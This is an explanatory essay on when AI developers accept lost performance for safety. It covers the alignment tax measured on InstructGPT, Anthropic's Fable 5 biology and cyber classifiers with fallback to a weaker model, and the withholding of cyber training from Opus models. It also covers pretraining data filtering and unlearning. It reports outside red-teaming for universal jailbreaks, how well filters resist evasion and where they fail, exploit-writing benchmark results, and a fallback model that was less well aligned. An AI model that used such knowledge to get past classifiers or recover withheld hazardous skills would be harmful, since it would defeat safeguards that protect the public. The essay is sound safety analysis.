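# When AI developers knowingly accept worse performance for safety or oversight

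## What counts as knowingly accepting worse performance

AI developers sometimes build or release a version of a system that does less, costs more or arrives later than another version they could have chosen, because they judge it safer or easier to oversee. Worse performance here means whatever the developer gives up by making that choice, whether ability, answered requests, computing power, time or revenue. These choices are evidence of whether companies will accept real losses for safety. They are easy to miscount because a company can describe almost any limit on a product as caution.

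A fairly clear case is the US company Anthropic's release of the language model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published two months later, says that Anthropic did this intentionally, expected it to frustrate legitimate users, and accepted this because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. The filter was a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags those in a forbidden category. Anthropic sent flagged questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them, an arrangement it calls fallback. Some of those questions were false positives, which are harmless requests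 that a classifier flags as dangerous.

Four features make this a knowing sacrifice, and they can serve as tests for other cases.

1. A better-performing option existed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, describes a twin product, Mythos 5, with the same underlying model and fewer safeguards, and a plan to let selected biologists use the model with the biology filter off.
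2. The developer knew about that option and about what it was giving up.
3. Safety or oversight was a stated reason for the choice.
4. The developer carried the choice out in a real system or release.

Knowledge is usually the hardest of these to establish from outside. An explanation that a company writes after customers complain is weak evidence of what it knew beforehand, so the August statement would be weak evidence on its own. But in its June announcement, Anthropic had already written that it wanted to release the model soon and safely, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A choice can meet all the tests even if it was unwise or did not last.

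### How a model is made, and where the costs fall

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer adapts the base model to its purpose, partly with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones (reinforcement learning).

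Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This improves results on hard problems and gives an overseer something to read, but it uses more computing for each question. Finally, the developer combines a model, such as GPT-5, with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a system that people can use, such as ChatGPT.

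Developers can add safety measures at any of these points, and the choice affects how good the evidence of lost performance can be. When the measure is a filter, two products can share weights and differ only in safeguards, so anyone with access to both can compare them. If the developer builds the measure into training, the unrestricted version may never have existed, and the loss has to be estimated from a stand-in.

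Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states for each test whether the testers used the model with or without its safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, so a card like this is good evidence that a developer knew of a performance loss, but weaker evidence of its size.

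The losses fall into five kinds. A developer gives up ability when the model becomes worse at some task, as when an early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT lost nearly 18 points on a reading test. It gives up answered requests when a safeguard blocks questions the model could answer, as happened with biology questions on Fable 5. Other measures add computing and delay to each answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to the model, and a second model reruns the request after a block. The monitorability tax, the extra computing or lost ability that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning useful to overseers, often belongs in this group too. A developer gives up time when it holds back a finished model, as Anthropic did when it kept its most capable class of models from the general public between April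 and June 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards. It gives up revenue when it turns buyers away, as Anthropic does when it advises against using Fable 5 for professional drug development.

A developer can often reduce one kind of loss by accepting another. Anthropic released its model with the crude biology filter instead of waiting for a finer one, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. This made the model available sooner, but it answered fewer requests than it would have with the finer filter.

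### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance lost by making a model safer or better behaved, compared with the same model without that work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes an early and unusually detailed measurement of this loss.

OpenAI started with GPT-3, which it had trained to continue text from the internet. Such models do not reliably do what a user asks, and they can produce falsehoods and abuse. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned from these by supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of a larger set of prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 so that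 its answers scored well with the reward model.

The result followed instructions much better but did worse on several standard academic tests. The table gives scores for the largest model, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher is better in every row, but the scales differ.

| Test | GPT-3 | After training on feedback | With pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
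| DROP (reading with simple reasoning) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning the researchers mixed in updates on text of the kind GPT-3 had first learned from, so that the training maximised a sum of three terms:

objective = reward − β × (drift from the fine-tuned model) + γ × (log-probability of pre-training text)

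The first term pulls the model towards answers that the contractors would prefer. The second penalises answers whose probability has moved far from what the supervised model would have given. The third keeps the model good at its original task of predicting ordinary text, and γ sets the weight of this term. With γ at zero, the scores fell as shown in the third column of the table. Setting γ to 27.8 worked well across model sizes. The researchers also tried the simpler fix of raising β, but in a smaller model even a hundredfold increase did not restore the lost scores.

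At the setting OpenAI chose, the remedy doubled the training time. But the full training run for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a unit of total calculation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's own training. In effect, OpenAI avoided a large loss of ability by using a small amount of extra computing.

The recovery was also less complete than the table suggests. When the prompts contained no worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, the model trained on feedback alone scored 13.08, and the model trained with the mix scored only 15.23. That last model therefore trailed GPT-3 by about 12 points without worked examples, compared with about 2 points with them.

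Later definitions keep this dependence in view. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, for instance, defines the tax as a plain difference in scores on a chosen set of general tests:

tax = score before safety training − score after it

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses that formula. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea to models that write out their reasoning, and explicitly counts no tax if the reasoning score stays the same or rises. Under both definitions, someone has to choose the tests before the tax can be calculated.

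Recent findings on the size of the tax are mostly encouraging. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, confine safety training to the small share of output tokens (words or pieces of words) that bear on safety, and report strong results on seven safety benchmarks with minimal loss on five general ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the first-stage training data and reports a marginal effect on general ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different aspects of it, and that together they do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss. That conclusion seems right, but researchers who propose a method have an interest in showing that it reduces performance very little, and they usually choose the benchmarks. Their results show that a low tax is possible, but do not establish that the tax is low in the models people actually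 use.

### When nothing was sacrificed

A sceptic can go further and deny that much of this is sacrifice, with InstructGPT as the best example. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors compared outputs on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

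The tests on which InstructGPT's performance fell were also a poor match for what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). It is hard to call that accepting worse performance, because most customers got a better product.

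During InstructGPT's training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and the finished model would follow a harmful instruction in most cases, so the gain was not mainly in safety. InstructGPT shows that an alignment tax can occur and that a developer can measure and shrink it, but it is at best a marginal case of knowingly accepting one. Customers who needed French translated may have gotten worse results, but even that is uncertain because the models on sale were trained with a slightly different method.

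The sceptic's point holds only when the safety work also gives users what they want, as it does when a model stops making things up. A biologist whose harmless question goes to a weaker model gets nothing in return. Selection may also affect which safety work reaches products. OpenAI observed that developers are less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at tasks people care about, and *Alignment Pretraining* makes the same argument about methods that are complicated to implement. If so, the safety work in products will tend to be easy to implement and to sacrifice little performance, and the lack of a visible sacrifice in a product is weak evidence of how much performance its developer would have given up.

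### Cases that fail the tests

Some losses are discovered only because outsiders look for them. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures what users in different languages lose to safety training, using four openly available models, among them Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Since the developers had released no version without the safety training, the study approximates one by altering the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. This method can reveal a real loss but not whether Meta or Alibaba knew of it and accepted it, and without such evidence the loss counts as a side effect. Outside measurements can also help confirm a tradeoff that the developer has already admitted. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions to Fable 5, which supports Anthropic's description of its own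 filter.

Prototypes don't count, for a different reason. Li and colleagues know that their *SafeSteer* method loses a little general ability in exchange for safety, but they present it as research and report no product that uses it. A research team loses very little by publishing a lower benchmark score, while a company can lose customers if its product has the same score.

A developer has no choice when it is compelled to accept worse performance. On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was about as large a loss of performance as a product can suffer, but the US government had ordered it through an export control directive, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would give up voluntarily. The redeployment is harder to classify. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier would flag more harmless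 requests during routine coding and debugging. The company knew about this drawback, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have accepted it without the earlier suspension.

Savings in money or computing capacity do not count as a sacrifice for safety either, even if a company describes them as caution, because the company wanted them anyway. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately, citing uncertain demand and limited capacity. It did not present the restriction as a safety measure. If it had, the claim would have deserved no credit, because a company short of chips would have imposed the same limit without any safety concern.

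### Mixed motives

Many cases fall between the clean ones and the failures because safety was one reason among several. Fable 5 also came with limits on requests for help in developing frontier language models, meaning those at the leading edge of ability. The day after launch, Willison (2026) quoted the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In the quoted passage, Anthropic justified the limits by saying that recent models can speed up their own development, and added that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. In the text of the card published with fallback classifiers for such requests, Anthropic explains more fully its worry that other developers might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It also concedes that it is unsure how severe this risk is.

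Both reasons may be sincere, but the commercial one might have been enough by itself, in which case the restriction is little evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. This weakens the case but does not disqualify it, because the test is whether safety was a stated reason, and companies seldom act for only one reason. Counting only decisions made solely for safety would leave almost no cases to study, and it would require knowledge of motives that outsiders do not have.

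A better guide is to ask who is made worse off. Limits on frontier model development fall partly on rivals whom Anthropic had already forbidden to use its product for that purpose, so it gives up little by blocking them. The biology filter is a much stronger case because it fell on paying customers whom the company said it wanted to serve. Even there, safety was not the only motive, since Anthropic wrote that it had put the coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The filter sacrificed performance for safety compared with an unfiltered release on the same day, but it also let Anthropic launch sooner than if it had waited for a more precise filter.

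## How to measure what a developer gave up

How much a developer appears to have given up depends on which model is used for comparison. Fable 5 did worse on some tasks than the same model without its new filters, but better on most tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had previously offered to the general public. Someone could therefore choose a comparison to support the claim that Anthropic gave up a lot, or that it gave up nothing.

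A fairer measurement starts with the developer's own statement of the choice, which shows what it knew and when. The evaluator next identifies the version the developer could have shipped instead, then compares the two versions on the same tasks under the same conditions. The last step is to ask who bears the loss, because a test's designers decide how much each task counts toward the score, and customers have their own priorities.

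Measuring a sacrifice requires comparing the release with the version that the developer had and held back, but the choice of comparison is often disputed. A defender of the Fable 5 release could say that Anthropic was never going to give everyone the unfiltered model, so the real alternative was Opus 4.8 for every request, and customers only gained. That is a fair account of what customers received, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic gave up, because Anthropic had the unfiltered model and held it back.

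### Which comparisons to trust

The best evidence comes from testing the same model weights with and without the safeguards. Nothing else differs, so any performance gap too large to be chance must come from the safeguards.

The next method is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what changes. OpenAI in effect ran one when it trained InstructGPT without the pre-training text, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran one on a reward for readable reasoning in its R1 model. Ablations can measure the effects of choices made during training, which switching off a filter cannot. But they require a second training run, which developers sometimes do on a smaller model to save money, and the loss there may be different.

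Comparing successive versions of a model is a much weaker method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5 scored 42.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Between the two versions, Anthropic had made the filters somewhat less prone to false alarms but had also trained a better model, so we can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed.

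A developer's statement alone is the weakest evidence of how much performance the developer gave up. It can show that the company expected a loss, but it seldom includes a number, and the company chooses what to mention.

Even comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5, which has identical weights, leaves out any performance lost to safety training, because both models had the same safety training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly, so they could not check the company's comparison.

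### Fable 5 against Mythos 5

Anthropic said in its June launch announcement that it chose to accept overly broad safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds that Fable 5 scores slightly lower on certain tests because of fallback to Opus 4.8. The card's summary gives scores on four tests for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version held back. The last column of the table shows how much of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 disappeared in Fable 5.

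| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software projects) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier tasks of the same kind) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 7% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 70% |

On the first three tests the filters made almost no difference. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is another matter, even though a drop of 3.7 points looks modest. Anthropic ran its 89 tasks five times each, for 445 trials. In 20.9% of them, or about 93, a filter stopped Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If the whole loss fell on those trials, its size there is:

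loss on affected trials = overall loss ÷ share of trials affected = 3.7 ÷ 0.209 ≈ 18 points

Put as a count, Fable 5 succeeded in about 16 fewer trials than Mythos 5, out of the 93 that fell back.

This calculation assumes that Fable 5 did exactly as well as Mythos 5 on the other 352 trials. That is reasonable, because the weights were the same and no filter switched the model, but results vary by chance between runs. If we treat each trial as an independent pass or fail, the standard error of the 3.7-point gap is about 2.3 points. This probably overstates the noise, since both versions attempted the same tasks. Still, the true figure could be much smaller or larger than the estimated 18 points.

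Opus 4.8's score when working alone is another reason for care. It was only 5.3 points below Mythos 5's on the full test. If the trials that fell back had been typical, handing them to Opus 4.8 would have lowered the overall score by about 1.1 points (20.9% of 5.3), rather than 3.7. The filters may fire mostly on tasks where Opus 4.8 is furthest behind, or taking over a half-finished task may be harder than starting one. Some of the difference may also be chance.

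The four tests largely leave out the subjects the filters were built for. Anthropic published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, because the filters fired so consistently that the model performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. The loss in cybersecurity is therefore roughly the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. On a test of writing working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But Anthropic intended most of this loss, and it hurts customers only when they have a good reason to write such attacks, such as testing their own defences.

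The same method gives smaller numbers in biology. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 3.5 points on data-analysis problems that human experts had solved and by 6.1 points on problems they had not. It led by 7.1 points at finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, and by 11 points on questions about patents. These gaps estimate what a biologist lost if every request fell back to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic wrote that most would, not all. The gaps may understate the loss in open-ended research. Anthropic found that its scientists, in blind comparisons, preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

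### How an average hides a concentrated loss

Outsiders who cannot run Mythos 5 can also find the affected tasks by scoring Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever it refuses and once with every refusal counted as a failure. When Vals AI did this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Its score on the firm's overall index, which combines tests of economically useful work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

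On about 38% of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then gave the right answer, which accounts for the difference between the two GPQA scores. The difference doesn't mean that Fable 5 knew little science. Customers without fallback lost more than a third of the answers, while those with it switched on lost about one point at most, allowing for differences between the two testers' methods. That estimate uses Anthropic's own score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions.

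In Anthropic's apps, fallback happened automatically. Software developers who used the model through its programming interface (API) got a refusal by default and had to set up fallback themselves. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports scores with fallback switched on and lists GPQA among the tests that fallback mainly affected.

The index is a weighted average, and it hardly moved because GPQA Diamond has almost no weight in it. For a 37.6-point fall on that test to coincide with a 0.22-point fall in the index, the test's weight must be at most 0.6%. That weighting may be sensible for a firm whose readers mostly want help with finance, law and software, but it makes the index nearly useless to a biologist. If 95 customers in 100 lose nothing and five lose 40 points, the average loss is two points, which is not what any customer experienced.

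The same pattern appeared in the next release. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting tasks completed with fallback as failures lowered the index from 67.87% to 66.85%. On SRE Bench, a test named for site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback. Counting these as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%, so more than half of the successes had relied on a weaker model. The lower score is a worst case, because a customer with fallback would have received those successful results.

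The comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which again share weights, is better evidence of the loss caused by the filters themselves. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic recorded 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a gap of 5.1 points. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice its own standard error. The earlier pair's gap on this test was about three points, but this is too little evidence to say that the loss grew between releases. Fable did score lower than Mythos on both versions of Terminal-Bench and in both generations of the model, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

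These losses appear to have fallen unevenly. Most programmers and office workers using Fable 5 lost little. Biologists and security specialists lost much of what was new in the model, and API customers who had not set up fallback got no answer to flagged requests. Vetted users of Mythos 5 kept the abilities that Anthropic unlocked for them. Anthropic itself lost only if disappointed customers spent less or went elsewhere, which benchmark scores can't measure.

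### Common errors

Many published comparisons use a score from the wrong version. The summary in the June system card gives only Mythos 5 scores for a number of tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects. A reader can easily assume that Fable 5, the public product, scored the same. A blog post by the software company Vellum lists 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro for Fable 5, but that is the Mythos 5 score. The error there is only 0.3 points, but the same mistake on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would add 3.7 points and hide the sacrifice completely. The trade publication R&D World was more careful, using an asterisk where Fable 5 had no score of its own and explaining that the two versions effectively match unless a filter is triggered.

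That exception matters for Humanity's Last Exam. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluated Fable 5 before release, found that it fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions. Fable 5 scored 53%, about six points below the 59.0% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 without tools. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two organisations ran the test, because Opus 4.8 also scored about four points or more lower with Artificial Analysis than with Anthropic. Measuring the loss would require testing both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the same conditions.

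Comparing results on different tasks is just as misleading. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the filters were triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. The gap of about five points could be due to the filters, or equally to the tasks that triggered them being harder to begin with. There is no way to tell without results from Mythos 5 on those tasks.

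Fallback rates cause a different confusion. The figures below differ but don't contradict each other, because testers count different things. Anthropic announced that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests and counts once if any of them falls back. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a filter, a 5% rate per session would mean a fallback on only about one request in 400. Artificial Analysis counted tasks and found fallback on about 8% of them, mostly scientific questions, while Anthropic counted trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found fallback on 20.9% of them.

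Fallback rates from the same test can look very different depending on whether they count attempts or steps. When Anthropic had Fable 5.1 rebuild programs from their compiled form, the fallback model completed at least one step in 72% of attempts, but fewer than 1% of all steps. Neither percentage measures how much worse the results were, because a step completed by a weaker model may be harmless or may determine whether the whole task succeeds. A fallback rate measures only how many people or tasks a filter affects, so measuring the loss in performance requires comparing scores with and without the filter.

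Benchmarks also differ from real use, so they can overstate or understate the loss. Graduate-level science questions trigger biology filters far more often than ordinary office work does, so GPQA exaggerates the loss for a typical customer. It may understate the loss for a researcher, because Opus 4.8's ability to answer a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that it can handle a week of work on a new protein. Launch-day scores can also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time.

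Finally, many accounts measure the loss but take the benefit for granted. Anthropic wrote in its June card that, in its judgement, its biology measures significantly reduced risk compared with releasing Fable 5 without them. This judgement is not a measurement of the benefit, though it may well be right, since the company had evidence that the unfiltered model could help expert teams with dangerous work.

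The cybersecurity evidence is better. On a test of attacks on the software engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model often worked for a while before anything stopped it. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and they found no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the filters across many kinds of request) in over 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. These results show that the filters are hard to evade, which is a benefit, but not how many attacks they prevent.

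A safeguard can also reduce safety. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallback switched on, several measures of good behaviour got slightly worse because the fallback model was less well aligned. But the fallback model is also weaker, so it is less able to help someone do harm.

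## Leaving dangerous skills out of training

The filters on Fable 5 left the underlying model's skills intact. A developer can instead try to build a model that lacks the dangerous skill, or has less of it, so that an attacker who gets past the filters gains less. But the lost performance is harder to measure than the loss from a filter, and harder to restore for customers with a legitimate use for the skill.

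### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can filter hazardous text out of the data before pre-training. In post-training, it can leave out practice on hazardous tasks, such as writing attacks on software. It can also let the model learn a skill and then reduce that skill through further training, which researchers call unlearning when the aim is to remove knowledge.

The main argument for leaving a skill out of training is that no clever prompt can then unlock it. Refusal training and classifiers only block access to an ability that the model still has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data gives stronger protection. O'Brien gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download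 them, remove the refusals and turn off the classifiers, and the developer cannot take the model back.

Filtering the data removes a skill most thoroughly but is inflexible. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls it a blunt instrument, because a developer that wants one version for a vetted biosecurity lab and another for the public has to train two models. Leaving out practice on the skill is much easier and may save money, but the model can still pick up the skill from text it has read or from related tasks. A developer can try training a skill down on a finished model, but Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, warn that unlearning methods often fail to remove the knowledge fully or damage other abilities.

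### Cyber skills in the Claude Opus models

During 2026, Anthropic tried to limit the cyber skills of several models it sold to the public. When it launched Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it wrote that during training it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities. It linked this to the risks that had led it to limit the release of its stronger model, Mythos Preview, a week earlier. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) pointed out that the company admitted the new product was weaker than Mythos Preview.

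Anthropic's announcement gave neither the method nor the size of the effect, so it is unclear how much of that weakness came from the experiment. The security blog jcmunera.pages.dev lists scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and calls the gap intentional. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so it would probably have trailed on this test anyway. Opus 4.7 also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 66.3%. Isolating the experiment's effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the experiment.

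According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that it had deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from two later models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The system card published with Opus 5 in July is slightly less definite. It says that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, which doesn't quite say that Anthropic decided against doing so. SecurityWeek also understood the company to be presenting the model's weaker attack skills as deliberate, so Anthropic probably left the training out knowingly.

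Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, with the filters off. In its OSS-Fuzz test, a model gets a starting point in a fully patched open-source program, with no hints, and has to find a flaw and build an attack that exploits it. The test covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. A model scores 0.2 for causing a memory-safety crash and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

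| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits of known flaws in Chrome's code engine | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

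Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working exploits. The counts of 4 and 13 are small, but Opus 5 does worse on both Firefox and ExploitBench.

The missing practice may not explain the whole gap, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have different weights. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness on dangerous tasks partly to its developer avoiding relevant training. That is plausible, since Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests of ordinary work. But a generally weaker model might also fall behind first on the hardest tasks, which include writing exploits.

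The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller gap. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack several simulated company networks. Opus 5 completed one in 8 of 10 attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold inside. The simulated networks contain planted weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so an attacker may have little need to write new exploits. If so, the omission protects mainly against attacks on well-maintained software.

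### Why an omitted skill partly returns

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are the best evidence that general improvement can produce a skill that a developer left out of training. Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from both, yet Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8 and wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits. Anthropic attributes the gains to general improvement, as it had earlier with Sonnet 5's cyber skills.

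The likely reason is that finding flaws overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A programmer who fixes a crash has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with each piece of data, run it and interpret the error. Someone looking for a security flaw does much the same, so training a model to debug also trains it to find flaws. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes further steps that most programmers never practise, such as arranging the program's memory so that an error gives the attacker control, and getting around defences built to prevent this. General training therefore probably helps less with exploits, though the table shows that it still helps a lot. Leaving out practice also does not remove what a model may have learned from descriptions of attacks in pre-training.

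The overlap limits what a developer can withhold without hurting its main customers. Anthropic could hardly have removed flaw-finding from Opus 5 without making it worse at writing secure code. It let every user search source code for flaws because it considered this a core part of developing software safely.

Although Anthropic left practice in dangerous skills out of Opus 5's training, the model came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, so the company also gave it filters much like those on Fable 5. Security professionals can apply to have some of these filters lifted, but approved applicants still get a model without that practice.

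Anthropic also kept developing the skill elsewhere. Mythos 5.1, its later restricted model, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests Anthropic reports for it. So the company gave up some performance in a widely sold product but not in its research as a whole. It probably lost little revenue, since most Opus customers want help with ordinary coding and office work. The choice meets the tests for a knowing sacrifice, but the sacrifice seems to have been fairly small and to have provided less protection as the models improved.

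### Experiments with filtered pre-training data

Filtering text before pre-training should remove more of a dangerous skill than leaving out practice does. Researchers have measured the effects of filtering by training matched models from scratch. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They then trained one model on the filtered data and another on the same number of unfiltered examples.

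The model trained on unfiltered data answered 33.7% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the knowledge that the test could detect:

share removed = (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

At the chosen threshold, the filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose or code. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance on hazardous knowledge, so there was little to remove. That makes it hard to tell how the filter would affect a much stronger model.

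The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents used the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data. When the researchers used it only to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest this happened because real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

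O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, went further in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological threats. They first searched every document for terms on a blocklist. In the strictest version, they removed every document with two or more of these terms, about one in twelve. In a less strict version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier, which let them keep many harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

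O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions, so they dropped the questions that models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a harder version of the test without visible answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

Next the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as the best post-training methods they tested. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but wore off quickly even with further training on harmless Wikipedia articles, which did not restore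 the knowledge in the filtered models.

Filtered models still answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. That matters for models that can search the web, although the researchers note that anyone with such a search tool could also use it without the model. Circuit breaking helped against supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers also doubt that filtering can prevent general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise facts.

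Their models were small and deliberately undertrained, so their finding of no general loss may not hold for a leading commercial model. Removing a twelfth of all documents could also do harm that standard benchmarks miss. More precise filters may reduce this risk. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced unwanted ability just as much and did less damage to useful ability.

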